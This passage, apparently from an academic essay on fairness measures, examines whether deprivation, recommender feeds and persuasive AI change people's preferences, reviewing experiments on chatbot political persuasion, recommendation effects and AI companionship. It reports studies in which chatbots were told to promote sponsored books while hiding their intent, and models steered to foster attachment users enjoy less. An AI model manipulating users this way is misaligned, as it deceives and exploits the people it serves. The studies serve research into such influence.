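The second constraint offers little protection on its own, because the system may have shaped the preferences that the person uses to judge what happened in retrospect. A version of Feed Bea who never felt cheated would endorse everything that happened to her. The third constraint is meant to limit such changes by capping both the gap from the baseline at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the period, but Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large the caps should be.

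Even a fairly strict cap might not protect Bea's claim on Ana. Suppose Bea's weight would have stayed at 1 without the feed, and the cap on the gap is 0.3. The feed could still lower her weight to just above 0.7, which is low enough to make Ana count as worse off.

The cap also limits beneficial changes. If Poor Bea's weight would otherwise stay at 1/2, a system that encouraged her to see people again could not raise it above 0.8. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when existing preferences reflect structural harm, and that preserving a person's agency may then require intervention. Designers would therefore have to decide whether Bea's existing preferences are acceptable before applying the constraints.

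### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

EU law already restricts some ways of influencing people. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5 of the AI Act, which would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final text, adopted in 2024, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans harmful systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

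The law is closest to Colburn's test but, unlike that test, it requires significant harm and covers manipulative techniques even if they are not hidden. It would cover Feed Bea only if the feed's methods counted as manipulative and the harm to her was significant. Even then, the law forbids the company's conduct but does not settle how a fairness criterion should treat the resulting preference.

### What replaces a preference that fails

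An evaluator who decides that Feed Bea's weight of 1/2 should not count has to choose another weight, as with laundering. The simplest choice is the weight from her earlier preference, but that preference has to pass the same test. If Bea had valued company only because her mother punished her for wanting to be alone, returning to the earlier weight would replace one badly formed preference with another. And someone deprived since childhood may have no earlier preference to return to.

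The evaluator could instead use a hypothetical preference, but the tests suggest different ones. Colburn's test suggests the weight Bea would keep after learning how the feed had influenced her, while Terlazzo's suggests the weight she would have formed with adequate options. The baselines that Ashton and Franklin describe differ too. If Feed Bea had never used a feed, her weight might now be 0.9, which would make her worse off than Ana. If she had used a feed that showed videos at random, her weight might be 0.7, which would make Ana worse off.

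A third answer is to leave Bea's present weight in the ranking and compensate her separately for the unfair way she acquired it. An advantage is that the company behind the feed would pay, instead of Ana, who had no part in it. To undo the feed's effect on Bea's income under the leximin rule, the company would have to pay her about 2.59, which is the 1.33 she would have received from Ana plus the 1.25 she now has to give Ana. Officials would also have to leave this payment out of the ranking, or about two-fifths of it would go to Ana under the rule. But to arrive at 2.59, the evaluator has to assume that Bea's proper weight is 1, and so still uses a replacement preference. A fixed payment would avoid this, though it might be far too large or too small. And if illness had isolated Bea, there would be no wrongdoer to pay her.

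The earlier preference seems the best choice for Feed Bea, who had it recently and wants it back. Poor Bea's old weight is years out of date, and nobody can say with much confidence what she would want now if she had never been poor. Compensation in kind may be better for her than money. Free bus fares and an introduction to a local club would give her adequate options before anyone had to decide which weight to use for her. There would then be good reason to count whatever weight she formed, even if it was still 1/2.

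## Whether deprivation changes preferences or only satisfaction

If free bus fares gave Poor Bea plenty of company, the weight she puts on company might return to 1 or stay at 1/2. Which is more likely depends on how people adapt to hardship. Equivalent income and the envy test are largely safe if hardship mostly changes how satisfied people say they are, but not if it also changes what they would give up to escape it. Researchers have studied satisfaction much more than these trade-offs.

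### Satisfaction after a loss

Some people return to good satisfaction scores after losing a limb but would still much prefer not to be disabled. This is good evidence that satisfaction can adapt while the direction of a preference stays the same, but weaker evidence that the whole preference ordering survives. Someone who would once have given half her income to have her leg back, and would now give a tenth, still prefers not to be disabled, but her equivalent income has risen from 50% to 90% of her actual income. Some disabled people, as Barnes emphasises, do not want to be without their disability.

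Across countries, average satisfaction is only weakly related to how common HIV is, yet hardly anyone would conclude that people don't mind being infected. But the comparison covers whole populations, in which most people are not infected, and it doesn't measure what anyone would give up to avoid the disease.

A recovery in satisfaction can also have several causes. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have treated adaptation too much like the way eyes adjust to light. The paper notes that people also change their aspirations, priorities and surroundings, and may describe the same feelings in different words. Only some of these changes affect a person's preference ordering.

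| Why Bea might report more satisfaction | What has changed |
|---|---|
| She now calls "satisfied" what she used to call "so-so" | Only her survey answer |
| She compares herself with other isolated people | Her frame of reference |
| She comes to care more about her garden than about friends | Her ordering |
| Her neighbours start to visit | Her bundle |

Satisfaction does not always recover, however. *One man's rags are another man's riches* (Burchardt 2004) used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare people with the same current income but different past incomes. People whose incomes had fallen over several years were less satisfied with their finances than people whose incomes had been steady, so they seem to have kept comparing themselves with their richer past. People whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied than those with steady incomes, which suggests that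 they had got used to the improvement. The year-to-year results fit this pattern less well, since people were less satisfied after a rise as well as after a fall.

Researchers from the World Bank and Russia's Higher School of Economics also found little adaptation to hardship. From 2002 to 2017, Russians at risk of falling into poverty were less satisfied with their lives and did not get used to the risk. Dang's working paper on adaptation to vulnerability in Russia found a similar lack of adaptation in how wealthy people said they felt, at different levels of education.

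Sen's contented poor person may therefore be more typical of people who have always been poor than of people who became poor as adults. Burchardt concludes that satisfaction is a flawed basis for judging inequality and recommends an objective standard, such as a list of capabilities. But the results equally support using equivalent income, which also ignores satisfaction. To choose between the two, we would need to know whether people's trade-offs had also changed, and Burchardt's comparison can't show that because it covers only satisfaction with income.

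### How much the measure matters in Russia

Fleurbaey and colleagues used their estimates of Russians' preferences in 2000 to calculate equivalent incomes from household spending. The reference levels were perfect health, not being unemployed, and a home of median value. The rank correlation between equivalent income and reported satisfaction was only 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the 1,715 people who gave the lowest satisfaction rating, 36% were in the bottom fifth by equivalent income and 9% were in the top fifth.

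| Bottom fifth, ranked by | Average spending, adjusted for household size | Average health (5 is best) | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,088 | 2.96 | 48 |
| Equivalent income | 2,096 | 2.26 | 60 |
| Satisfaction | 3,409 | 2.85 | 47 |

A government that helped the least satisfied would therefore help people who were younger, healthier and considerably richer than those with the lowest equivalent incomes. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015) followed Russians from 1995 to 2003 and again found that who counts as worst off depends on the measure. *Does the choice of well-being measure matter empirically?* (Decancq and Neumann) similarly compared five measures in Germany and found that less than 1% of people were in the bottom tenth on all five.

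These gaps show that the choice of measure matters, but they do not measure adaptation. Satisfaction and equivalent income can also differ because of people's personalities, their mood on the day or errors in the estimates. These errors could be large. The bottom fifth by equivalent income had an average equivalent income of 31, which implies that they would give up nearly everything they spent in exchange for good health, a job and a median home.

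The reason is that spending had a weak effect on satisfaction in the data, and health had a strong one. Consider an older person without higher education who spends 2,000 and rates their health at 2 out of 5. Health has a coefficient of 0.276 for this person and the logarithm of spending has one of 0.217, so their equivalent income is about

2,000 × exp(−3 × 0.276 / 0.217) ≈ 44

For a younger person in the same position, the coefficient on health is only 0.078 and the equivalent income is about 680. Older people plausibly care more about health, but it is hard to believe that they would accept living on a fiftieth of their current spending in exchange for it.

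### When satisfaction adaptation looks like preference adaptation

Estimating preferences from satisfaction creates another problem. Suppose satisfaction in a survey rises with a × ln y + b × ln c, where y is income and c is company. The estimated weight on company is then b/a. If a and b are equal, the weight is 1 and Bea's equivalent income is 10.

Now suppose that isolated people get used to being alone, so that a lack of company lowers their reported satisfaction by only half as much as before. They would still give up as much income for company, but b has halved. The researcher estimates a weight of 1/2 and an equivalent income of 14.1, the same as if Bea's ordering had changed. If people instead get used to their incomes, as Burchardt found for rising incomes, a falls. If a halves, the researcher estimates a weight of 2 and an equivalent income of 5. The estimate stays correct only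 if people get used to both goods to the same degree.

Equivalent income is immune to satisfaction adaptation in theory, but a common way of calculating it is not. *Measuring Multidimensional Well-being* (Decancq, 2018) lists this among the method's problems, along with its low explanatory power and its reliance on averages for whole groups.

Panel data solve part of the problem. In *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2016) used 53,873 observations from nine waves of the Russian survey between 1995 and 2005. Observing the same people repeatedly let them correct for lasting differences in how cheerfully people answer, and for changes in the national mood. But these corrections don't remove adaptation to a particular good, which changes how strongly that good affects satisfaction.

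They also assumed that each person's preferences stay constant, and estimated them for sixteen groups defined by age, sex, education and whether people live in the countryside. They estimated that unemployment lowers equivalent income by about 4% for a young woman in a town who has no higher education, and by about 93% for an older, highly educated man. The woman may really care less about having a job, but she may also have better alternatives, or have grown up expecting little from paid work. They count all of these as a difference in preferences.

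One result counts against widespread preference adaptation. Decancq and colleagues found that people in worse housing tended to put more weight on housing, whereas adaptation would lead them to put less weight on it. The rank correlation between the quality of people's housing and the weight they put on it was between −0.32 and −0.39 in every wave. For health, the correlation was close to zero. When the researchers randomly reassigned preferences among people, inequality in equivalent income fell, because people had tended to care more about what they lacked.

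This is only weak evidence, since the weights belong to groups. Rural people, for example, may put more weight on housing than townspeople do, but less than they would have if they had lived in better homes. Group weights also hide individual changes. If Bea alone lost interest in company, she would still receive her group's weight and keep her claim on Ana. She would lose that claim only if much of the group had changed. *Does going beyond income make a difference?* compares income and equivalent income in the EU from 2007 to 2011. It goes further by using one set of preferences for a "representative EU citizen", so no country's hardship could show up as a difference in what its people want.

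### Patients and the public

A more direct method is to ask people about trade-offs. Health economists often ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. The answer concerns how a person ranks two lives, so it doesn't depend on what they mean by "satisfied".

Patients often value life with their condition more highly than members of the public do when they imagine it. Suppose patients say that ten years with a condition is as good as eight in full health, while the public says six. Patients would then give up two of the ten years for a cure, while the public would give up four. A health service that relied on patients' answers would therefore give the cure a lower priority than one that relied on the public's.

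This gap could come from preference adaptation, if patients have stopped caring about activities they can no longer do. Or the public may be misinformed, picturing the shock of the diagnosis and forgetting the years of ordinary life that follow. Researchers could test this by giving members of the public detailed accounts of living with the condition. If their answer rose from six to nearly eight, missing information would explain most of the gap.

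Asking the same people before they fell ill, during the illness and after a cure would help even more. If they said six, then eight, then eight again, they probably learned something about the condition and still believe it. If they went back to six once they were well, their preference seems to have changed with their health, as the farm worker's may change with where the worker lives.

### Lessons, television and aspirations

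New ideas about what is possible might also reveal whether deprivation had led people to want less. A school system in India could randomly choose schools for classes on gender equality, or cable television might reach some villages years before similar ones nearby. Comparing these schools or villages with the others could show that the classes or programmes caused a change, but the kind of change researchers could identify would depend on what they recorded.

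| Result among girls | What it measures | How it could arise without a change in what girls want |
|---|---|---|
| More say that women should be free to work | A belief about what is right | They now know which answer the interviewer hopes for |
| More expect to go to college | A belief about their chances | They have learned that colleges would admit them |
| More stay at school | A choice under constraint | Their parents have changed their minds |
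| More are happy with their lives | Satisfaction | The classes are enjoyable |
| More would accept a lower income in return for schooling | A trade-off between bundles | They now think that school is better than they had believed |

Only the last result concerns an ordering of bundles, and new information could explain even that. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to ask girls what they think school is like, and perhaps give a third group of schools the facts without the discussion.

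If the classes do change what girls want, that would show that the girls' earlier preferences depended on their surroundings, but their new preferences do too. A critic could say that the girls were persuaded to want schooling in class, just as they had been persuaded not to want it in their village. To answer the critic, a defender has to argue that the classes gave the girls more ideas to choose between, or left them freer to make up their own minds, which is a claim about how the preference was formed.

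### What a choice with few options reveals

Deprived people may choose as they do only because their options are bad, so their choices alone don't show that their preferences have adapted. For example, a woman may stay with a violent husband because her other options are worse.

Bea's bus fare shows how little such choices can reveal. Suppose travelling to see people would give her all the company she wants. She would pay up to 10 for the trip if her weight is 1, and up to 5.9 if it is 1/2. With either weight, she stays at home if the fare is 11 and goes if it is 5. Her choice shows which weight she has only if the fare is between 5.9 and 10. At 8, for example, she goes if her weight is 1 and stays at home if it is 1/2.

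Deprived people often cannot buy a good at all, or face prices so high that not buying it reveals little about their preferences. Offering them a lower price is therefore a better test than observing their existing choices. But if Bea turns down the journey at a price of 8, she may only be mistaken about her neighbours or afraid of the walk from the bus stop, so those possibilities have to be checked separately.

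### A design that could detect preference adaptation

A convincing study would measure trade-offs before people lose something and again afterwards. It would be wrong to isolate people for research, but researchers could study a council that closes some bus routes and keeps similar ones open. Before and after the closures, they would ask people along all the routes how much income they would give up for company. They could use a method Decancq describes, which charts one person's indifference curve with halving questions like those in the Dutch survey. They would also ask about satisfaction and about what people believe their neighbours are like.

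Two years later they would repeat every question. They would need to ask about the same bundles as before, such as an income of 20 with half as much company as a person wants, because someone who has become lonelier may offer more for an evening out now that they have so few, even if they still rank the bundles the same way. The answers of people on the routes that stayed open would show how much tastes change anyway as people get older.

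| Effect of the closure | Satisfaction | Beliefs about company | Income people would give up for company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options only | Falls and stays low | Same | Same |
| Satisfaction adaptation | Falls, then recovers | Same | Same |
| Misinformation | Could go either way | Less accurate | Changes, but returns once they know the facts |
| Preference adaptation | Could go either way | Same | Less |

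Answers about imaginary bundles may be careless, so the researchers could also offer some people real journeys at a price like 8 and see whether they accept.

The last row would still include people who had discovered that they like solitude and people who had trained themselves to need less company. Restoring the bus service on some randomly chosen routes would help to distinguish them from people who had adapted to what was available. If people's interest in company returned with the buses, even though they had always known what their neighbours were like, they had probably adapted. If it did not return, they might have learned something about themselves, or they might have lost a habit that takes years to rebuild. Interviews could help identify people who chose to become more self-sufficient, since they can usually say so.

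Researchers cannot use this design for someone who has been isolated since childhood, because they have no earlier ranking to compare with. They could only give her more company and see whether she came to want it. If she did, they would know that her old preference had depended on her circumstances, but they could not tell how much of the change was recovery and how much was a new taste.

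## Whether recommender systems and persuasive AI change preferences

Researchers can pay volunteers to use a different social media feed or talk to a chatbot for a month, though they cannot isolate people to see whether they stop wanting company. By assigning volunteers at random, they can tell whether the exposure caused a change. Much of this work is recent, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) still listed the causal effects of recommender systems among the field's open problems.

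The experiments measure people's opinions of films, policies and politicians, or which books they buy. These can change without changing how much income a person would give up for company or health. Equivalent income and the envy test depend only on such trade-offs.

### Beliefs about the options

A recommendation might lead people to choose a film by reminding them that it exists, suggesting that they would enjoy it, or changing what they like. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of reminders from that of information on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not stream them.

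For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly split the site's top 750 film recommendations into three groups. Over the next six months, the site recommended films from only the first group. The researchers asked users how good they expected films in the second group to be, which brought those films to mind without recommending them. They left the third group alone, and users watched 1.2% of those films. Asking about a film raised this figure by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the figure by 1.8 points.

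Most of the effect therefore came from information. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. This is more like Bea learning that her neighbours are good company than like Bea losing interest in them. An evaluator who corrects mistakes of fact would welcome the change, as long as the predictions are accurate. A shop, unlike MovieLens, might have a commercial reason to mislead its users.

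Repeated exposure could also change tastes themselves. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models this possibility. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulating film viewers came to give higher ratings to genres they were shown too often, but neither result is evidence about people.

### Political opinions

Conversational AI can shift political opinions substantially in a few minutes, but most of the shift fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a position, and then rated the statement again. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.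 In one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Giving the models personal information about participants increased the effect by less than half a point on average.

Shifts were smaller for elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a think-tank summary, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the study's effects lasted more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may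 differ in a real campaign.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for much longer. They compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Among the 2,782 people who rated the issues again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

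Changes to people's feeds have had smaller effects than conversations designed to persuade them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder 1,256 participants' X feeds for a week during the 2024 US election campaign. For some participants, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down, and for others it added more of them. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Seeing fewer such posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment showed no effect on these emotions.

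None of this shows a change in how people rank bundles for themselves. Someone might come to support a new tax because a chatbot explained what it would pay for, while still caring about income, health and companionship as much as before.

### True and false claims

The AI's advantage over people seems to come from the amount of information it provides. In the 2026 experiments, unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI.

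A conversation like this can improve people's judgment if the AI's claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches, and other research in which talking to an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Someone whose opinion changes this way has learned something, and it would be a mistake to discard the new opinion just because an AI produced it.

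But the same approach works with falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories, and found in their own 2025 experiments that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that chatbots' factual claims are especially unreliable when they support right-wing positions.

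People are also bad at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. An evaluator deciding whether Bea's chatbot informed or misled her would therefore need to know what it told her, and can't rely on her impression of it.

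### Effects that last because the feed has changed

Two large field experiments found effects that seem to outlast their cause. A change in people's tastes would explain this, but in both cases there is another explanation.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved several opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave somewhat higher priority to policy areas such as immigration and crime. Neither party identification nor hostility between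 parties changed significantly.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no detectable political effects from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had also led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see with the algorithm off. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. The lack of an effect when the algorithm was switched off therefore does not show that it had permanently changed what people thought. Users had also chosen their original setting themselves, so those who started with the algorithm may have differed from those who started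 without it in ways the researchers could not observe.

In the other experiment, described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in which celebrities recorded videos telling people to go to bed. For a week, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 in a control group. Use of the app during those hours rose by 14.75%, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

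The effect is surprisingly large, since only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Luo and colleagues think the platform's recommender had been showing some viewers too few celebrity videos, and that it learned from their responses to the reminders that they already had a taste for them. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

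On this account, viewers' tastes stayed the same and the system became better at serving them. In almost every category, treated users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown. This could be because the recommender was choosing better videos or because people had come to like watching videos more.

Bea's behaviour could mislead an evaluator in the same way. If her feed had learned to show her quiet evenings at home, she might stay in for months after the original push ended, and she would appear to put less weight on company than before. Replacing the feed might be enough to restore her interest in her friends.

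### Books and donations

Shopping experiments come closer to people's own bundles. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book they would receive. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

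| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, but told to hide its intentions | 40.7% |

Without labels, fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot noticed any bias. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

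Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But many of the books may also have suited a reader about equally well, in which case the chatbot only influenced which of them the reader chose and left the reader little worse off.

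When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had already kept it. The drop in the search group was only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Some people evidently valued their choice less once they knew how they had come to make it, a reaction that matters for Christman's test of autonomy.

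Salvi and colleagues measured a real trade-off, the choice between a book and a dollar, but only after the conversation. To find out whether the chatbot changed how someone ranked a particular book against money, they would have needed to ask about that book beforehand too. Even then, a higher valuation might only mean that the reader had learned what the book was about.

One of the 2026 persuasion experiments had a longer follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate in any part to Save the Children. People who had talked with an AI fundraiser gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, while people who had talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

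AI can therefore change how people divide real money, at least for a day. The amounts were small, each person had only one conversation, and giving to charity differs from giving up income for one's own health or company. But the result is a reason not to assume that a large immediate change will last.

### Wanting and liking

Repeated conversations may have different effects from a single one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They measured separately how much people liked the conversations and how much they wanted to continue them. Liking and wanting usually go together, but people can keep craving something that they enjoy less and less.

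All participants used the same model, Llama 3.1, but Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking its replies were by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity. At one extreme the replies were cold and formal, and at the other the model expressed emotions and talked about itself as a friend might. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or political issues. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation during the month, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

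| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | 7.4 points higher on average | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | 10.3 points higher on average | Gap shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on average | Gap grew |
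| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |

People enjoyed the warmer AI less over time but grew more attached to it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warmer versions produced one additional such person for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of warmth. A single conversation with a warmer version had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later.

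Relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. But people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Liking corresponds roughly to satisfaction, while wanting is closer to a preference ordering. If only liking had fallen, this would look like satisfaction adaptation, which an ordinal criterion could ignore, but a rise in wanting is harder to ignore. Suppose Bea, whose income is 20, wouldn't have paid for a chatbot at the start, but after a month she would pay 2 to keep it, although she enjoys it less. If the company then charges her 2, her equivalent income falls from 10 to (20 − 2) × 0.5 = 9. Under leximin, Ana's payment to her rises from 1.33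 to 2, so Ana helps pay for a want that the company created.

But Kirk and colleagues did not ask what people would give up to keep their AI, which would have been stronger evidence than sadness and stated intentions. Their closest measure was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the study. Overall, 44% did, with no statistically significant difference between the warmer and colder versions.

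Wanting an AI more also doesn't imply wanting people less. The trial measured loneliness and social connection, but the weight someone puts on company can change while their loneliness stays the same. App Bea's companion app lowers the weight she puts on company from 1 to 1/2, but this trial cannot show whether real apps have that effect.

Kirk and colleagues found that most people still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend, but the relationship-seeking versions moved them 14.5 points towards seeing it as a friend. An evaluator who describes her bundle by letting users decide whether talking to a chatbot counts as company would be relying on a judgment that the chatbot has already influenced.

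### How close the findings come to preference orderings

The rise in wanting is the best evidence in these experiments that AI can change a preference ordering, but it is indirect. The donation experiment measured a real trade-off directly and found a large change that was no longer detectable within five months. Most of the other results concern beliefs, political opinions or choices on a single day, so they don't show that AI leaves orderings unchanged.

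Who owes whom depends heavily on whether a preference change lasts. Suppose one conversation lowers the weight Bea puts on company from 1 to 1/2, and the effect fades about as fast as the changes in political opinion did in the two Hackenburg studies.

| Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining | Bea's weight on company | Bea's equivalent income | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
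| The same day | 100% | 0.5 | 14.1 | Ana |
| One month | About 40% | 0.8 | 11.5 | Bea |
| Ten months | About 14% | 0.93 | 10.5 | Bea |

An evaluator who questioned Bea the same day would take money from her, but one who waited a month would give her some. Waiting would not help if she talked to the chatbot every evening, since each conversation could renew the effect before it faded. Experiments with a single conversation may therefore understate the effect on regular users.

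Small average effects can also hide large individual ones. An average rise of 5.8 points in people's intention to seek AI companionship could mean that everyone changed slightly or that a few people changed a lot. Under leximin, a change in only a few isolated people could still alter who owes a transfer to whom.

### A decisive study

A better experiment would measure how people trade income against human company before they start using a companion chatbot, and again long after they stop. Researchers could recruit several thousand adults who do not already use one and randomly assign them to a warm companion, an equally capable but formal assistant, or no chatbot for six months. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show the effect of warmth, and comparing both with the group that had no chatbot would show the effect of having one.

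Before and after, participants would answer the same questions as in the proposed study of bus closures, and some would receive real offers, such as a place at a weekly club. Researchers would also ask participants how much they enjoy the chatbot and what they would pay to keep it.

The questions about trade-offs would have to be fairly precise. With an income of 20, Bea would give up 10 for full company when her weight is 1, and about 8 when it is 0.74, the point at which Ana becomes worse off. A survey too imprecise to distinguish these answers could miss a change large enough to reverse the transfer. Surveying several thousand people would be enough to detect a difference this large between group averages, but probably not to identify which individuals had changed.

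After six months, everyone would lose access to the chatbot. The researchers would repeat the questions immediately and a year later, then give participants accurate information about local clubs and neighbours and ask again. If people in the warm-companion group were willing to give up less for human company, when that difference appeared or disappeared would help to explain it.

| Explanation | While they have the companion | Just after they lose it | A year later |
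|---|---|---|---|
| The companion was serving as company | Less | Back to normal | Back to normal |
| It persuaded them, but the effect faded | Less | Less | Back to normal |
| It gave them false beliefs about other people | Less | Less | Less, until they learn the facts |
| It changed their preferences | Less | Less | Less, even when they know the facts |

The same method would work for recommender systems if every participant got a fresh account with the same neutral feed when the experiment ended, so that old recommendations and followed accounts could not prolong the effect.

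Losing access might distress people who had become attached to their companion, so the researchers would have to monitor them and perhaps withdraw access gradually. Following Salvi and colleagues, they could also tell a random half of the participants, before the last round of questions, exactly how the companion had encouraged their attachment. If the informed half became willing to give up more for human company than the other half, some of the informed participants had presumably kept their new preference until then only because they did not know where it came from.

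## Fairness tests applied by systems that shape preferences

Machine-learning researchers have adapted the envy test to judge automated decisions and recommendations. The result depends on preferences that the system being tested may have helped shape. A company can therefore pass the test by treating people better or by changing how they rank the treatment they already get.

### Preferring one's own treatment

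Many fairness tests in machine learning require parity, for example that a bank's model approve loans for men and women at the same rate. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, thought this could be too strict, because a bank might achieve it by turning down more women without approving more men. They proposed two alternatives. Let B_z(θ) be the share of group z that gets a good outcome, such as a loan, under decision rule θ. "Preferred treatment" lets each group have its own rule and requires, for all groups z and z′,

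B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′)

"Preferred treatment" requires that no group would get more loans if the bank judged it by another group's rule. "Preferred impact" requires each group to do at least as well as it would under a system that met the parity requirement.

This test measures a group's "preference" only by its share of good outcomes. The bank can't raise that share by changing what women want, so the test is hard to manipulate through their tastes. But it also ignores differences in taste, and Zafar and colleagues note that some members of a group may not want what benefits the group as a whole.

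Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, apply the envy test to individual users. Let π^m be the policy that selects recommendations for user m, and let u^m(π) be the value of policy π to that user. A recommender is ε-envy-free if, for all users m and n,

u^m(π^n) ≤ u^m(π^m) + ε

A recommender system is envy-free if no user would gain more than a small amount ε by receiving someone else's recommendations. Do and colleagues prefer this test to equal satisfaction, partly because it doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Some users are harder to please, so a platform can often equalise satisfaction only by giving everyone else worse recommendations. Envy-freeness doesn't require this, because nobody envies anyone when every user gets the best recommendations available for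 them.

An auditor can test whether one user, Bea, envies another, Ana, by sometimes showing Bea the recommendations Ana would have received and recording how Bea responds. The auditor stops after finding a user whose recommendations Bea values more than her own, or after ruling out that she would gain more than ε from any other user's recommendations. During the test, the auditor keeps Bea's recommendations nearly as good for her as usual. A looser version for large platforms requires only that most users would gain little from most other users' recommendations.

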